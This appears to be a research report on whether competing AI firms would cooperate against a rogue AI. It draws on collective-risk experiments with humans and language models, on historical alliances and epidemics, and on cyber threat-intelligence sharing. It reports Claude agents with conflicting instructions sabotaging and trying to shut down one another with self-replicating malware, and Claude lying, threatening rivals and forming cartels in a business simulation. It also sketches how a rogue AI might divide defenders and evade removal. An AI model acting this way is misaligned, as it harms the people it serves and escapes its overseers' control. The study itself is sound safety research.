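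Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of having an enemy from the effect of being in danger. They put 120 people into groups of three for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, a computer drew a random probability that the group would fail and earn nothing, which members could reduce by contributing money. Half of the groups read that they were a company that might lose to rival businesses, and the other half read that their company might run out of money in an uncertain economy. Neither half faced an actual opponent.

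Mentioning rivals raised contributions by 7.4 percentage points of what people had available to spend. The size of the danger mattered more: a threat that was 50 points higher raised contributions by about 12 points. The effect of mentioning rivals seemed to fade as the danger grew, and when failure was very likely, groups contributed similar amounts with or without it. Barclay and Benard cite an earlier study by Jordan and colleagues in which people gave more when they had to reach a threshold, whether or not the threshold came from a competing group. Describing a rogue AI as an enemy might therefore help most at the start, when the danger still looks small.

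Barclay and Benard also let players pay to change the danger level that the others saw, without changing the real one. On average, players exaggerated the danger and profited from it. The richest member of each group spent about 1.50 laboratory dollars per round on this, which induced the other two to contribute roughly 1.80 more between them. Alder and Birch would each have reason to suspect that the other's warnings were inflated, even if both sincerely wanted to defeat the rogue. A neutral body that independently measured the danger could make warnings more believable.

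Only one of these experiments concerns groups that already disliked each other. *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* tested whether a common enemy would make 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats more willing to learn from each other. Participants first read about a threat from Iran and Russia, a patriotic event or something unrelated to politics. They then did a task in which they could learn from a partner. The researchers presented this partner as a supporter of the other party, but it was a bot. Reading about the common enemy had no significant effect on Democrats but made Republicans less willing to learn from their partner. Republicans who took part after the crisis with Iran began were even less willing. Reading about an enemy is very different from being attacked by one, but the result is a reason not to assume that news of a rogue AI would make hostile governments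 listen to each other.

### Letting a program play

If AI systems handled the response to a rogue AI, people would make most of their choices in advance, by deciding how the systems should behave. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a simple version of this in the collective-risk game, with groups of six and a 90 per cent risk of loss. In one version, each participant chose one of five programs to play for them. Three programs gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A fourth gave only if the others had given little in the previous round, and the fifth gave only if they had given enough. In a second version, participants set the program's rules themselves. They could not change anything once the game had started.

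Groups that chose a ready-made program reached the target in 13 of 15 games, and groups that wrote their own rules did so in 7 of 8, compared with 8 of 12 for groups that played in person. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who sees others holding back may feel betrayed and stop paying, while a program keeps following its rules. The samples are small, and two more successes among the groups that played in person would almost have closed the gap.

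Most participants said they would rather play in person next time, even though delegating had a higher success rate. Those who had written their own rules were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made program. The researchers also ran 16 groups in which three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups. Eleven of these groups succeeded, about the same proportion as with people alone. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had given more than the programs, although the programs had given very slightly more. If a joint response to a rogue AI went badly, Alder's managers might similarly blame Birch's AI and take back control, which would remove the commitment that made delegation useful.

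A larger experiment casts doubt on the benefit of delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 per cent risk of loss if they missed it. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups that delegated did no better than groups that played in person. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, delegation significantly lowered the success rate, which was 91 per cent for groups that played in person.

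The people who delegated were not more selfish than those who played in person. Their programs contributed in more rounds and, with three options, also gave more in total. But the totals varied widely between groups, so some went far over the target while others fell short. Some groups may also have chosen to gamble, because at a 50 per cent risk a group that gives nothing can expect to earn as much as one that hits the target exactly. The two experiments suggest that delegation makes people more willing to contribute but less accurate, and accuracy would matter greatly in containing a rogue AI because an effort that fell just short would still fail.

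### Language models in the same game

A language model can read the whole history of a game and recalculate after every round, so it ought to avoid the errors of a fixed program. Huynh and colleagues tested this with models from five developers in 3,950 collective-risk games. The games kept the original rules, with risks of loss from zero to 100 per cent. The models were inexpensive ones that companies might deploy in large numbers, so stronger models may behave differently.

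In the first set of games, six copies of the same model played together. Four of the five models gave about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also gave when there was no risk, even though giving could only lose them money. Removing moral language from the instructions made little difference. When the researchers then added a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered, three of the four models that had given at zero risk gave much less.

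| Model | Games in which six copies reached the target | Units given at zero risk | Units given at zero risk when told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 36.7 |

A model's success rate is an incomplete measure of how well it played. Copies of Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but they kept paying long after the group was safe and lost 80 per cent of what they could have earned. Copies of Qwen3-235B gave steadily for nine rounds and then nearly all gave nothing in the tenth, so they almost always missed a target they could easily have reached.

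A principal can reduce a model's generosity with a single instruction, such as the sentence about payoffs. This supports part of the inheritance view, that AI systems would bring their principals' attitudes into a joint defence. But the instruction reduced cooperation less when cooperating was in the model's own interest. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 7.7 units at a 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at a 90 per cent risk, which is close to how a well-informed selfish player should behave. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave a full share at both risk levels. At the higher risk, the instruction greatly reduced only Qwen3-235B's contribution, to about 10 units.

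Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether contributing or holding back would earn more. Three of them mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed about the same. Birch could therefore learn little about what Alder's AI would do in an emergency by asking it, and would have to watch it act in a realistic exercise instead.

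In another 1,500 games, each group combined two models from different developers, which is closer to a joint defence by competing companies. A single unreliable member could greatly reduce a group's chance of success. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had not given enough extra to make up for it. Similarly, in each of the two groups of Barrett and Dannenberg's students that failed despite knowing the threshold, one person had given far less than they had pledged.

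Groups could make up the shortfall if their other members gave more than they needed to. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 tended to do this, and their groups still succeeded with one copy of Qwen3-235B among them. This suggests that incumbents should plan to do more than the minimum, perhaps by having two companies search each data centre. However, generosity also encouraged free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units when it played with copies of itself, but only 10.5 alongside five copies of Grok 4.20.

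Market competition might make this worse. In the collective-risk game, whoever gives least always finishes ahead of the rest of the group, whether or not the group reaches the target. Huynh and colleagues used their results to simulate users gradually switching to whichever model earned the most. With only six players, the least generous model, Qwen3-235B, became the most common. At a 90 per cent risk, this lowered the success rate to 47 per cent, from 76 per cent when users picked models at random. With 30 players in randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became the most common at moderate and high risks, because a model that made its own groups fail lost too much. This shift appeared with only seven or eight players, but the six-player result may still be relevant because few companies build the most advanced AI, and they may all be in one group. The result depended on users responding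 fairly strongly to differences in earnings, so it is best taken as an illustration of how competition could favour less generous models.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

The models in these games had no rival principals. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an article by a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an Anthropic experiment that came closer. Anthropic had several Claude agents work on the same software and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. Anderson writes that they often went to extremes but does not give a rate.

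All of these agents came from one developer, but their shared character and training did not make them cooperate. They fought over conflicting instructions, even though the matter was trivial. The inheritance view would predict this, except that the agents went much further than any sensible principal would want. The experiment included no outside threat, so it cannot show whether one would have made them stop.

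Training also affects how an AI treats its rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened competitors and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. Firms and states would want their AI systems to resist manipulation by a rogue AI, but this result suggests that poorly designed training for this could make the systems worse at cooperating with one another.

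### An opponent that adapts

None of these experiments pits AI agents serving rival principals against a rogue that responds to their actions. Even the human opponent in the experiment by Ke and colleagues could only decide how much to spend. A rogue AI could offer one incumbent a private deal, and in these games a single defector could make a group fail. The rogue could also forge warnings, or spread further whenever the incumbents seemed close to removing it. Groups would therefore probably succeed less often against a capable rogue than they did in the laboratory.

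Other features of the experiments make their results too pessimistic. Students who stand to lose €15 have little reason to think hard about the problem, and they cannot sign contracts or punish another player later. Executives who might lose their companies would think much harder about it. The language models played for numbers in a prompt, not money, and adding a single sentence changed how some of them played. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Alder and Birch would cooperate. The effect of an unknown threshold is a better guide, because it was very large and follows from incentives that incumbents would share.

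AI developers could run more realistic tests with their own systems, but they have published very few. Anderson found only two examples in the reports that developers release with new models. One was Vending-Bench Arena, and the other was a set of basic tests of how well copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 work together.

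## Historical cases of rivals facing a common danger

Laboratory games show how incentives work, but their players have far less at stake than governments do. Some governments have had to decide whether to work with a rival they feared when they risked losing their country. Three of the six cases below concern a human enemy, two concern disease, and one concerns warnings between adversaries. In each case, it matters how visible the danger was, how evenly it affected the rivals, what they shared and withheld, how long they cooperated, and who gained afterwards.

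### Britain, France and the Soviet Union, 1938–39

By the end of March 1939 the danger from Germany was plain. Hitler had taken part of Czechoslovakia under the Munich agreement of September 1938, and in March he occupied Prague and seized Memel from Lithuania. Carley's *Fiasco* (2020) cites an April poll in which 87 per cent of Britons favoured an alliance with France and the Soviet Union and 7 per cent opposed it. The military case for the alliance was also strong, because the Red Army could mobilise 100 divisions at once, while Britain could send two to France in the first weeks of a war.

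On 17 April 1939 the Soviet government proposed a military alliance with Britain and France that set precise obligations for each country. The talks failed in August. On 23 August the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany instead, and nine days later Germany invaded Poland.

Each side suspected that the other wanted someone else to do the fighting. Stalin announced in March that his country would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister that the Soviets "would be delighted to see other people fight" Germany and Japan. Both men had some grounds for suspicion. France had signed a mutual assistance pact with Moscow in 1935, but *Who Betrayed Whom?* (Carley, 2019) describes how French negotiators first removed automatic help and any military provisions. Soviet diplomats therefore insisted on exact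 wording in 1939 and read every vague British draft as an escape clause. They were right at least once, because Chamberlain boasted privately of a formula that would let Britain avoid its commitments.

The Soviet Union also had no border with Germany, so its army could reach Germany only through Poland or Romania, and Poland refused to let Soviet troops in. The Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, gave this as the reason for ending the talks, as the United Press Association's *Farewells in Moscow* reported that August. The problem had come up every year since 1934. Joint defence against a rogue AI could face the same problem if two rivals agreed to remove its copies but a third, whose data centres held many of them, distrusted both.

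Historians have argued for nearly eighty years, by Hucker's count, about who was to blame for the failure of the 1939 alliance talks between Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Carley blames mainly the British, who sent their military delegation to Moscow in August on a slow merchant ship, without written credentials and under instructions to negotiate "very slowly". Photiadou (2021), in *Article Review 1052*, agrees that Chamberlain's influence was enormous but thinks Carley underplays British concessions. Britain accepted a three-power treaty in May, agreed in June to name the countries it would protect, and later dropped its demand that the political agreement come first. Stalin had also executed or imprisoned many of his own commanders, which made him look like a weak and unpredictable ally. On either account, the threat was visible and the public wanted an alliance, but the governments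 spent the four months they had testing each other's sincerity.

### How a threat can buy off one defender

Germany succeeded in Moscow partly because it could make an offer that Britain and France could not. The pact's secret protocol, which Fordham University reproduces, put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere of influence and divided Poland roughly along the Narev, Vistula and San rivers. Britain and France could hardly offer Polish land, since they were trying to protect Poland. Germany gave up very little because the land it offered belonged to other countries.

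In return Hitler avoided a war on two fronts. Chamberlain told him explicitly in a letter on 22 August that Britain would fight, but Rossi (1949) argues in *The Russo-German Alliance* that the letter had no effect because Hitler knew he had already escaped the larger danger.

The Soviet leaders knew about Hitler's ambitions in the east when they made this deal. Maxim Litvinov, their foreign minister until May 1939, had taunted German diplomats with *Mein Kampf*, in which Hitler set out his plans to expand eastward. In November 1940 the two governments were still discussing whether the Soviet Union might join the Axis, although Hitler was already planning to invade it. He invaded in June 1941, 22 months after the pact. Stalin had gained territory and time to rearm, but Germany had used the same time to defeat France and take over the resources of most of Europe.

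The pact suggests that a sensible government might accept a promise from a rogue AI, even though nobody could enforce it. A government under threat compares that promise with its ally's, and may trust neither.

Suppose that C is choosing between an alliance with A and a separate deal with the rogue. The alliance is worth 10 to C if A does its part and −10 if C ends up fighting alone. Let q be the probability, in C's judgement, that A will do its part. The alliance is then worth

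10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

If the deal is worth 2 to C after allowing for the chance that the rogue will cheat, C should choose the alliance only when q is above 0.6. If the rogue raises its offer to 6, q must be above 0.8.

The rogue could also change q without changing its offer, for example by letting C discover that A was also talking to the rogue. Something like this happened in July 1939, when the press learned that a British trade minister, Robert Hudson, had met a senior German economics official. Chamberlain's government was in fact still open to negotiating with Berlin, so the Soviets had reason to be suspicious even without German propaganda.

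### The Grand Alliance, 1941–45

Months of diplomacy had failed to produce an alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union. In July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the two governments promised to help each other and not to make a separate peace. The United States entered the war that December, and in May 1942 the British and Soviet governments turned their agreement into a twenty-year treaty.

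By this point in the Second World War, the Allies could no longer doubt the threat from Germany, but their losses were very unequal. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, compared with fewer than half a million people each from Britain and the United States. While the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, Stalin repeatedly accused his allies of delaying their landing in France, which came in June 1944.

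Under Lend-Lease, which supplied allies on easy terms, the United States sent the Soviet Union more than $11 billion of goods. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* lists 400,000 vehicles, 14,000 aircraft, 13,000 tanks and 4.5 million tons of food. An American Historical Association pamphlet, *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945), estimated that Lend-Lease supplied about 10 per cent of British war equipment and a smaller share of Soviet equipment, though it also quotes Stalin's toast in Tehran that the allies could not have won without American machines.

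American aid to the Soviet Union strengthened the United States' next rival, as a believer in relative gains would have predicted. Not Even Past, a history website, argues that the Soviet Union would have won on the Eastern Front without the aid, but that American supplies helped the Red Army reach Eastern Europe before British and American troops could. Still, it is hard to call the aid a mistake, since a slower Soviet victory would have meant a longer war for everyone.

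The allies shared intelligence much less evenly. From 1943 the British and Americans worked closely together on enemy codes. Britain passed some of what it learned from German messages to Moscow but disguised the source. Both countries hid the atomic bomb project from Stalin, who found out about it from spies. Sharing this kind of knowledge was riskier than sending trucks, which wear out, because a rival who learns how to break codes or build a bomb still knows how after the war. AI companies might behave similarly, readily lending each other servers but refusing to explain how they had detected the rogue AI.

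Germany tried again to divide the alliance. In April 1945 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered to surrender to the western powers alone. They refused and told Stalin. They had announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to convince him that they would not make a separate peace. Even so, Stalin had been furious a few weeks earlier when he learned that American intelligence officers had met an SS general to discuss a surrender in Italy. The alliance survived because Germany was nearly beaten and had little left to offer. The Cold War began within about two years of the victory.

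### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

China's Nationalists and Communists had been fighting each other for years when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, still put destroying the Communists first. He changed course only in the winter of 1936, after two of his own generals kidnapped him and made him accept a United Front with them. When full-scale war came in 1937, the Communists organised their troops into two armies that formally belonged to the Nationalist army but kept Communist officers, as The China Project's *The New Fourth Army Incident* (2021) explains.

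This was formally closer cooperation than the Grand Alliance achieved, but the two parties still competed for control of the countryside. In December 1940, after clashes in central China, Chiang ordered the Communists' New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze by the end of the year. According to Benton, in *Maogate at Maolin?*, its headquarters column left its base on 4 January 1941, and Nationalist forces surrounded and destroyed it. Lai (2013), in *A War Within a War*, puts the Communist dead at about 9,000 and calls the incident the largest clash between the two parties during the war with Japan. An encyclopedia article, *New Fourth Army incident*, gives a lower figure of 7,000 dead, captured or missing.

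Xiang Ying, who led the column, favoured closer cooperation with the Nationalists than most Communist leaders did. Other Communist units had gone north as ordered and then routed Nationalist troops there, and Chiang attacked Xiang partly in revenge. He therefore punished the Communists who had been easiest to work with. A joint defence could make a similar mistake if Alder cut off a helpful team at Birch because another part of Birch had been copying Alder's data.

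The two parties did not formally end the United Front, and both continued to fight Japan, but they no longer cooperated meaningfully. Once the United States entered the war, each could expect the Americans to defeat Japan and had reason to save its strength for fighting the other. Historians usually see the incident as a moral victory for the Communists, who could present themselves as patriots whom Chiang had betrayed. The Communists won the civil war in 1949. Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist, had meanwhile broken with Chiang and worked with Japan, leading a government under Japanese occupation from 1940.

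The Chinese rivals were fighting over the same territory, which probably explains much of the difference from the Grand Alliance. American and Soviet troops did not meet until April 1945, so for most of the war neither could take territory from the other. Alder and Birch compete for the same customers every day, so their situation is closer to that of the Chinese rivals.

### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, called on the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year. The WHO agreed in principle, after what *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes as intense negotiations. Very little then happened, because the United States was funding a campaign against malaria and saw the Soviet plan as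 competition. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*.

The United States changed its position on smallpox eradication in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation in poorer countries. Supporting eradication was an inexpensive way to look cooperative. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* similarly concludes that the Cold War first prevented the collaboration and later drove it. The full campaign began in 1967 and eliminated the disease in 1977.

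The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion out of roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine. It gave 1.4 billion directly to countries that had smallpox between 1958 and 1979, and 298 million through a WHO fund between 1967 and 1984. The United States gave about 192 million doses, but it also paid $25 million directly towards a $98 million international bill and was the largest donor to the WHO, which covered much of the rest.

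Manela attributes the smallpox programme's success partly to senior politicians' lack of interest in it once they had approved it, which let mid-level health officials run it without much interference. Donald Henderson, the American in charge, raised problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine privately to avoid embarrassing officials in Moscow. The WHO could also accept credit that neither superpower would have given to the other. An independent body might play the same role for AI companies, which would rather not announce that a competitor had rescued them.

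The smallpox campaign did not depend on general trust between the two governments. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalls that each side strongly suspected the other might use smallpox research for weapons. Former Soviet scientists later revealed that their country had been producing the virus for that purpose. The campaign could go ahead because donating vaccine did not require either government to open its secret laboratories. Joint defence against a rogue AI would sometimes require that kind of access, particularly if investigators needed to compare the rogue AI with a developer's private models.

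### COVID-19

COVID-19 spread to almost every country within months, so every government had a direct interest in stopping it. On 11 January 2020 a team of Chinese scientists published the virus's genome without waiting for official permission, and vaccine developers abroad started work within days. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

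The dispute over the earliest COVID-19 data has never ended. After an international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, the head of the WHO said the team had struggled to obtain raw data. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group was still asking China for genetic sequences from early patients and information about laboratories in Wuhan. China has the best access to the evidence and may have the most to lose from what it shows. Birch would be in the same position if the rogue AI turned out to descend from its model, and this case suggests that outsiders might still be waiting for Birch's files years later.

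Governments also competed over vaccines. Covax, an international scheme for distributing them fairly, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half of them. India stopped most exports when infections rose at home. Even countries on good terms had disputes. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

The superpowers shared more against smallpox, which hardly threatened them, than against Covid-19, which was killing their own citizens. Soviet patients did not need the vaccine that the Soviet Union sent to India in 1970, but in 2021 voters at home wanted every exported dose. This complicates the earlier finding that rivals cooperate more easily when a threat would hurt them equally. An evenly spread threat removes the worry about relative gains, but it also means that everybody needs the same resources at the same time, which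 for a rogue AI would include engineers and spare servers.

### American warnings to Iran and Russia

Under a policy called the "duty to warn", US intelligence agencies tell other governments, including hostile ones, about planned attacks on civilians. Two attacks in early 2024 tested this policy. ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, carried out both, and in each case the United States and the government of the country attacked already regarded the group as an enemy.

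American officials warned Iran more than a week before two explosions killed 95 people in the city of Kerman on 3 January. They later said the warning was specific about the location and early enough to be useful. RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack* reports that Iran's state news agency denied there had been a warning and quoted a security source who said that, even if there had been one, Washington would only have been protecting itself from retaliation. Terrorism Monitor's *Iran Attacks Non-ISKP Targets in Retaliation for Kerman Bombing* says that Iran accused Israel and the United States of involvement, then attacked groups that had nothing to do with the bombing. Despite the denial, the Iran Times (2024) thought that Iranian security forces might have used the warning.

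More is documented about the warning to Russia. The Washington Post reported that on 6 March American officials told the Russian security services that Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, was a possible target. The officials also named ISIS-K, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The next day the American embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. On 19 March President Putin called the warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later gunmen killed at least 144 people at the hall.

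Russia did respond to the warning. The day after receiving it, the security services announced that they had prevented an attack on a Moscow synagogue, which American officials had also mentioned. A cloakroom attendant at Crocus City Hall described staff briefings and stricter searches with dogs. Some American officials guessed that the Russians relaxed when nothing happened in the following days. A warning about a rogue AI could fail in the same way if Birch kept its engineers on alert for a weekend after Alder's message, then sent them home while the rogue AI was still waiting to act.

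Russian officials afterwards said the information was too general, and Putin tried to blame Ukraine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that the Kremlin treated the warning as proof of American involvement. The more a sender knows about a threat to its enemy, the guiltier it can look. If A told C exactly which of C's servers a rogue AI had entered, C's officials would ask how A knew.

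Distrust had not always stopped Russia from using American information. In 2017 Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip, which the Kremlin said had been enough to find and arrest people planning to bomb a cathedral in St Petersburg (MPR News, *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings*, 2017). He thanked the Americans again in 2019. Relations were much worse by 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the tips also differed. The 2017 tip led police to particular suspects, while the 2024 tip identified a place and a group and was wrong about the timing. These cases therefore can't show how much distrust mattered. Russia also received a warning in March 2024 from Iran, a friendly government (Kozioł, *Russia Shifts Counter Terrorism into War Propaganda*, 2024), and the attack still succeeded.

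### Reading the six cases together

| Case | Visibility of the danger | How evenly it fell | Shared | Withheld | How long cooperation lasted | Who gained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Plain by March 1939 | Poland was first in line | Draft treaties | Firm commitments, passage through Poland | No alliance after four months of talks | Germany, and the Soviet Union until 1941 |
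| Grand Alliance | Unmistakable | Soviet losses were far heavier | Weapons, food, some intelligence | Code-breaking methods, the atomic bomb | About four years | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| Chinese United Front | Plain | Both parties lost territory and troops | A formal chain of command | Real control of troops | About four years in substance | The Communists |
| Smallpox | Obvious in patients, remote from the superpowers | Mostly on poor countries | Vaccine, money, laboratory work | Weapons research | Ten years of full effort | Nearly everyone |
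| COVID-19 | Unclear for weeks, then obvious | Worldwide, in waves | The virus's genome | Early patient data, many vaccine doses | Patchy throughout | No government clearly |
| American warnings to Iran and Russia | Mainly to the sender | On the receiver | The group and the likely place | How the sender knew | One message at a time | Neither government |

None of the three wartime alliances, including the one that failed, formed early enough to prevent the war. Walt's balance-of-threat theory can explain why rivals eventually combined, but in Europe and China much of the damage had been done by then. The smallpox campaign was also slow, taking nine years to go from proposal to proper funding, but smallpox was not getting stronger in the meantime.

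Six cases are too few to show a reliable pattern, and they are not a fair sample. Wars that happened are better known than wars that were prevented. If Britain, France and the Soviet Union had formed an alliance in May 1939 and Hitler had backed down, historians might now treat that summer as a minor crisis, and few people would cite it as an example of cooperation between rivals. Successful warnings are even harder to count, because foiled plots usually stay secret. The 2017 tip is public only because the Kremlin announced it. In these respects, well-known cases probably make cooperation look rarer than it is.

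The smallpox example has the opposite bias, because it is the only success among the seven attempts to eradicate a human disease that CSIS counts. The campaign against malaria was also international and well funded, but the Soviet Union regarded it as an American bid for influence, and it fell far short of its goal. The historical record also cannot include any case in which the danger destroyed all the defenders.

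The three wars also overlap too much to count as separate evidence, because they were parts of one world conflict and Stalin affected all of them. Lai traces the New Fourth Army incident partly to Stalin's paranoia about the West. Governments or political parties made the decisions in all six cases, so companies like Alder and Birch have no direct counterpart. Security firms' response to the Conficker worm, a program that began copying itself across the internet in 2008, is a closer match.

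### How a rogue AI would differ

The defenders in these cases usually had time to recover from a bad start. In 1941 the Red Army retreated hundreds of miles and lost millions of soldiers before it stopped the Germans outside Moscow, but the Soviet Union still had factories and troops further east. Britain was protected by the Channel. Incumbents may have far less time to recover. If a rogue AI could enter most of their systems within days, an agreement that took three weeks to sign, as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union did, would come after the decisive part of the contest.

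An alliance usually forces a single enemy to divide its forces, but a rogue AI's ability to copy itself would also weaken this advantage. Germany feared a war on two fronts because a division in France could not fight in Russia at the same time. A rogue AI could move its effort between Alder's network and Birch's almost instantly and run another copy on every server it captured, though its total computing power would still limit it. Attacking it in two places would help only if the defenders removed copies faster than it could replace them.

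A rogue AI would also have no capital to capture and no government to sign a surrender, so the defenders could not easily tell when they had won. Smallpox was similar, since it remained a danger until health workers had found the last case. But Manela points out that smallpox was unusually easy to find, because the virus could not hide in animals and practically everyone who caught it without immunity had visible symptoms. A good vaccine had also existed since 1796. The campaign could therefore stop trying to vaccinate everybody and concentrate on people around each outbreak. A rogue AI would be trying to avoid detection, and defenders might have to work out how to stop it while the crisis was under way.

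The lack of territory does make it easier for the defenders to help each other. In 1939, Britain and France could not reach Poland, and the Soviet Union could not enter it without permission, whereas an engineer at Alder can send Birch a detection tool in seconds. Incumbents would worry less about an ally's army occupying their land and more about what the ally's software might read or leave behind on their systems.

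The most worrying difference is that a rogue AI could approach every incumbent on the same afternoon, offering each a different deal that included research stolen from the others. Hitler could also offer his rivals deals against one another, but he had to work through ambassadors over several months, and outsiders noticed. In the summer of 1939 the cartoonist David Low drew Nazi envoys waiting outside the Soviet foreign minister's door. A virus cannot offer China a deal against the United States, which may be one reason why cooperation against disease can survive so much hostility.

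The allies of 1941 answered this danger by promising not to make a separate peace, and each could check the promise fairly well by watching whether the others' armies were still fighting. Incumbents would need an equally visible sign that each was keeping its promise. For example, Alder and Birch could agree to let an outside inspector count the rogue's copies in both companies' data centres every few hours. If the count stopped falling at Birch but kept falling at Alder, Alder would at least know to ask why.

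## How competing firms share cyber threat intelligence

Cybersecurity companies decide every day, on a small scale, whether to help a rival against a common enemy, a decision governments seldom face. They compete for the same customers, and each sees attacks that the others would like to know about. The industry uses the term threat intelligence for information about attackers, their methods and their traces that helps others defend themselves. Researchers and auditors have measured how much of it companies share and the losses that result when they keep it private, so the data are better here than for wartime alliances.

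### What companies share, and through whom

The simplest kind of threat intelligence is an indicator of compromise, a trace that a computer can match automatically, such as the internet address of an attacker's server, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Companies also share descriptions of how a particular group breaks in and what it does next, and details of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in. *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025) lists ten types, from technical indicators to attribution and general advice. Indicators are the easiest to share because they reveal little about the sender, but they are also the easiest for attackers to replace.

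Organisations can take threat intelligence from free public lists, buy it, or trade it within a trusted group. Leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, according to *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020). The trusted groups include information sharing and analysis centres, most of which serve a single industry such as banking. MS-ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, sends its members reports and automated feeds, and has charged for membership since June 2025 (MS-ISAC, *What is Cyber Threat Intelligence?*).

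These centres have free-riders. An organiser of a rival scheme told TechTarget that only the big members of the financial centre shared anything, while about 500 others, including credit unions with two employees, just used what they received. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances. Free-riding does little direct harm, but it makes the centre depend on a few large members' willingness to keep sharing.

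Competing security companies exchange intelligence through the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit organisation. It grew out of a handshake between two chief executives in 2014 and made sharing a condition of membership. SecurityWeek reported that each member had to supply at least 1,000 new malicious programs a day. Members had to have found them within the previous 48 hours, and the programs could not already be on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many security products. The organiser received a daily report of which members had fallen short, and those members got an angry phone call. According to Computerworld, the Alliance later replaced the quota with a points system that took account of the information's value and required 10,000 points a day. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* points out that members cannot pay to avoid contributing.

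The Alliance can enforce its rule that members contribute data because it can withhold its own data from those who don't. Established AI companies could exchange information about a rogue AI in the same way, but a strict quota would exclude small companies, which might be the first to notice something odd.

Daniel, the Alliance's president, argues that sharing is good for business because a security company's advantage comes mostly from how it analyzes and uses data. He has an interest in recruiting members, but the argument is plausible for companies that all buy or collect similar raw data. It fits AI developers less well. The raw data that Alder would need from Birch includes records of what customers do with Birch's products, which would be useful to Alder's sales team.

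### The cost of keeping lists private

In phishing, criminals build a copy of a bank's website and trick customers into typing their passwords into it. Banks hire "take-down" companies to get these sites removed. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, analysed six months of phishing-site lists from several sources, including two take-down companies that did not share their lists with each other. They could therefore see when one company knew about a site and the company hired to remove it did not.

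The companies hired to remove phishing sites thought they did so within hours, but the average site survived for days. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, explains much of the difference. Sites lasted about five days longer when the hired company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called the model behind that figure rough and ready, but it covered only two companies in a market with several more.

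Firms withheld web addresses because sharing them would help a competitor serve its client. Free-riding is a poor explanation, since passing on an address takes almost no effort. An executive at Cyveillance, one of the companies in the business, objected on the researchers' blog that firms had spent heavily to find these sites quickly. He argued that if they had to hand the results to weaker competitors, the best firms would move their staff and money into other products, and banks would end up with worse protection.

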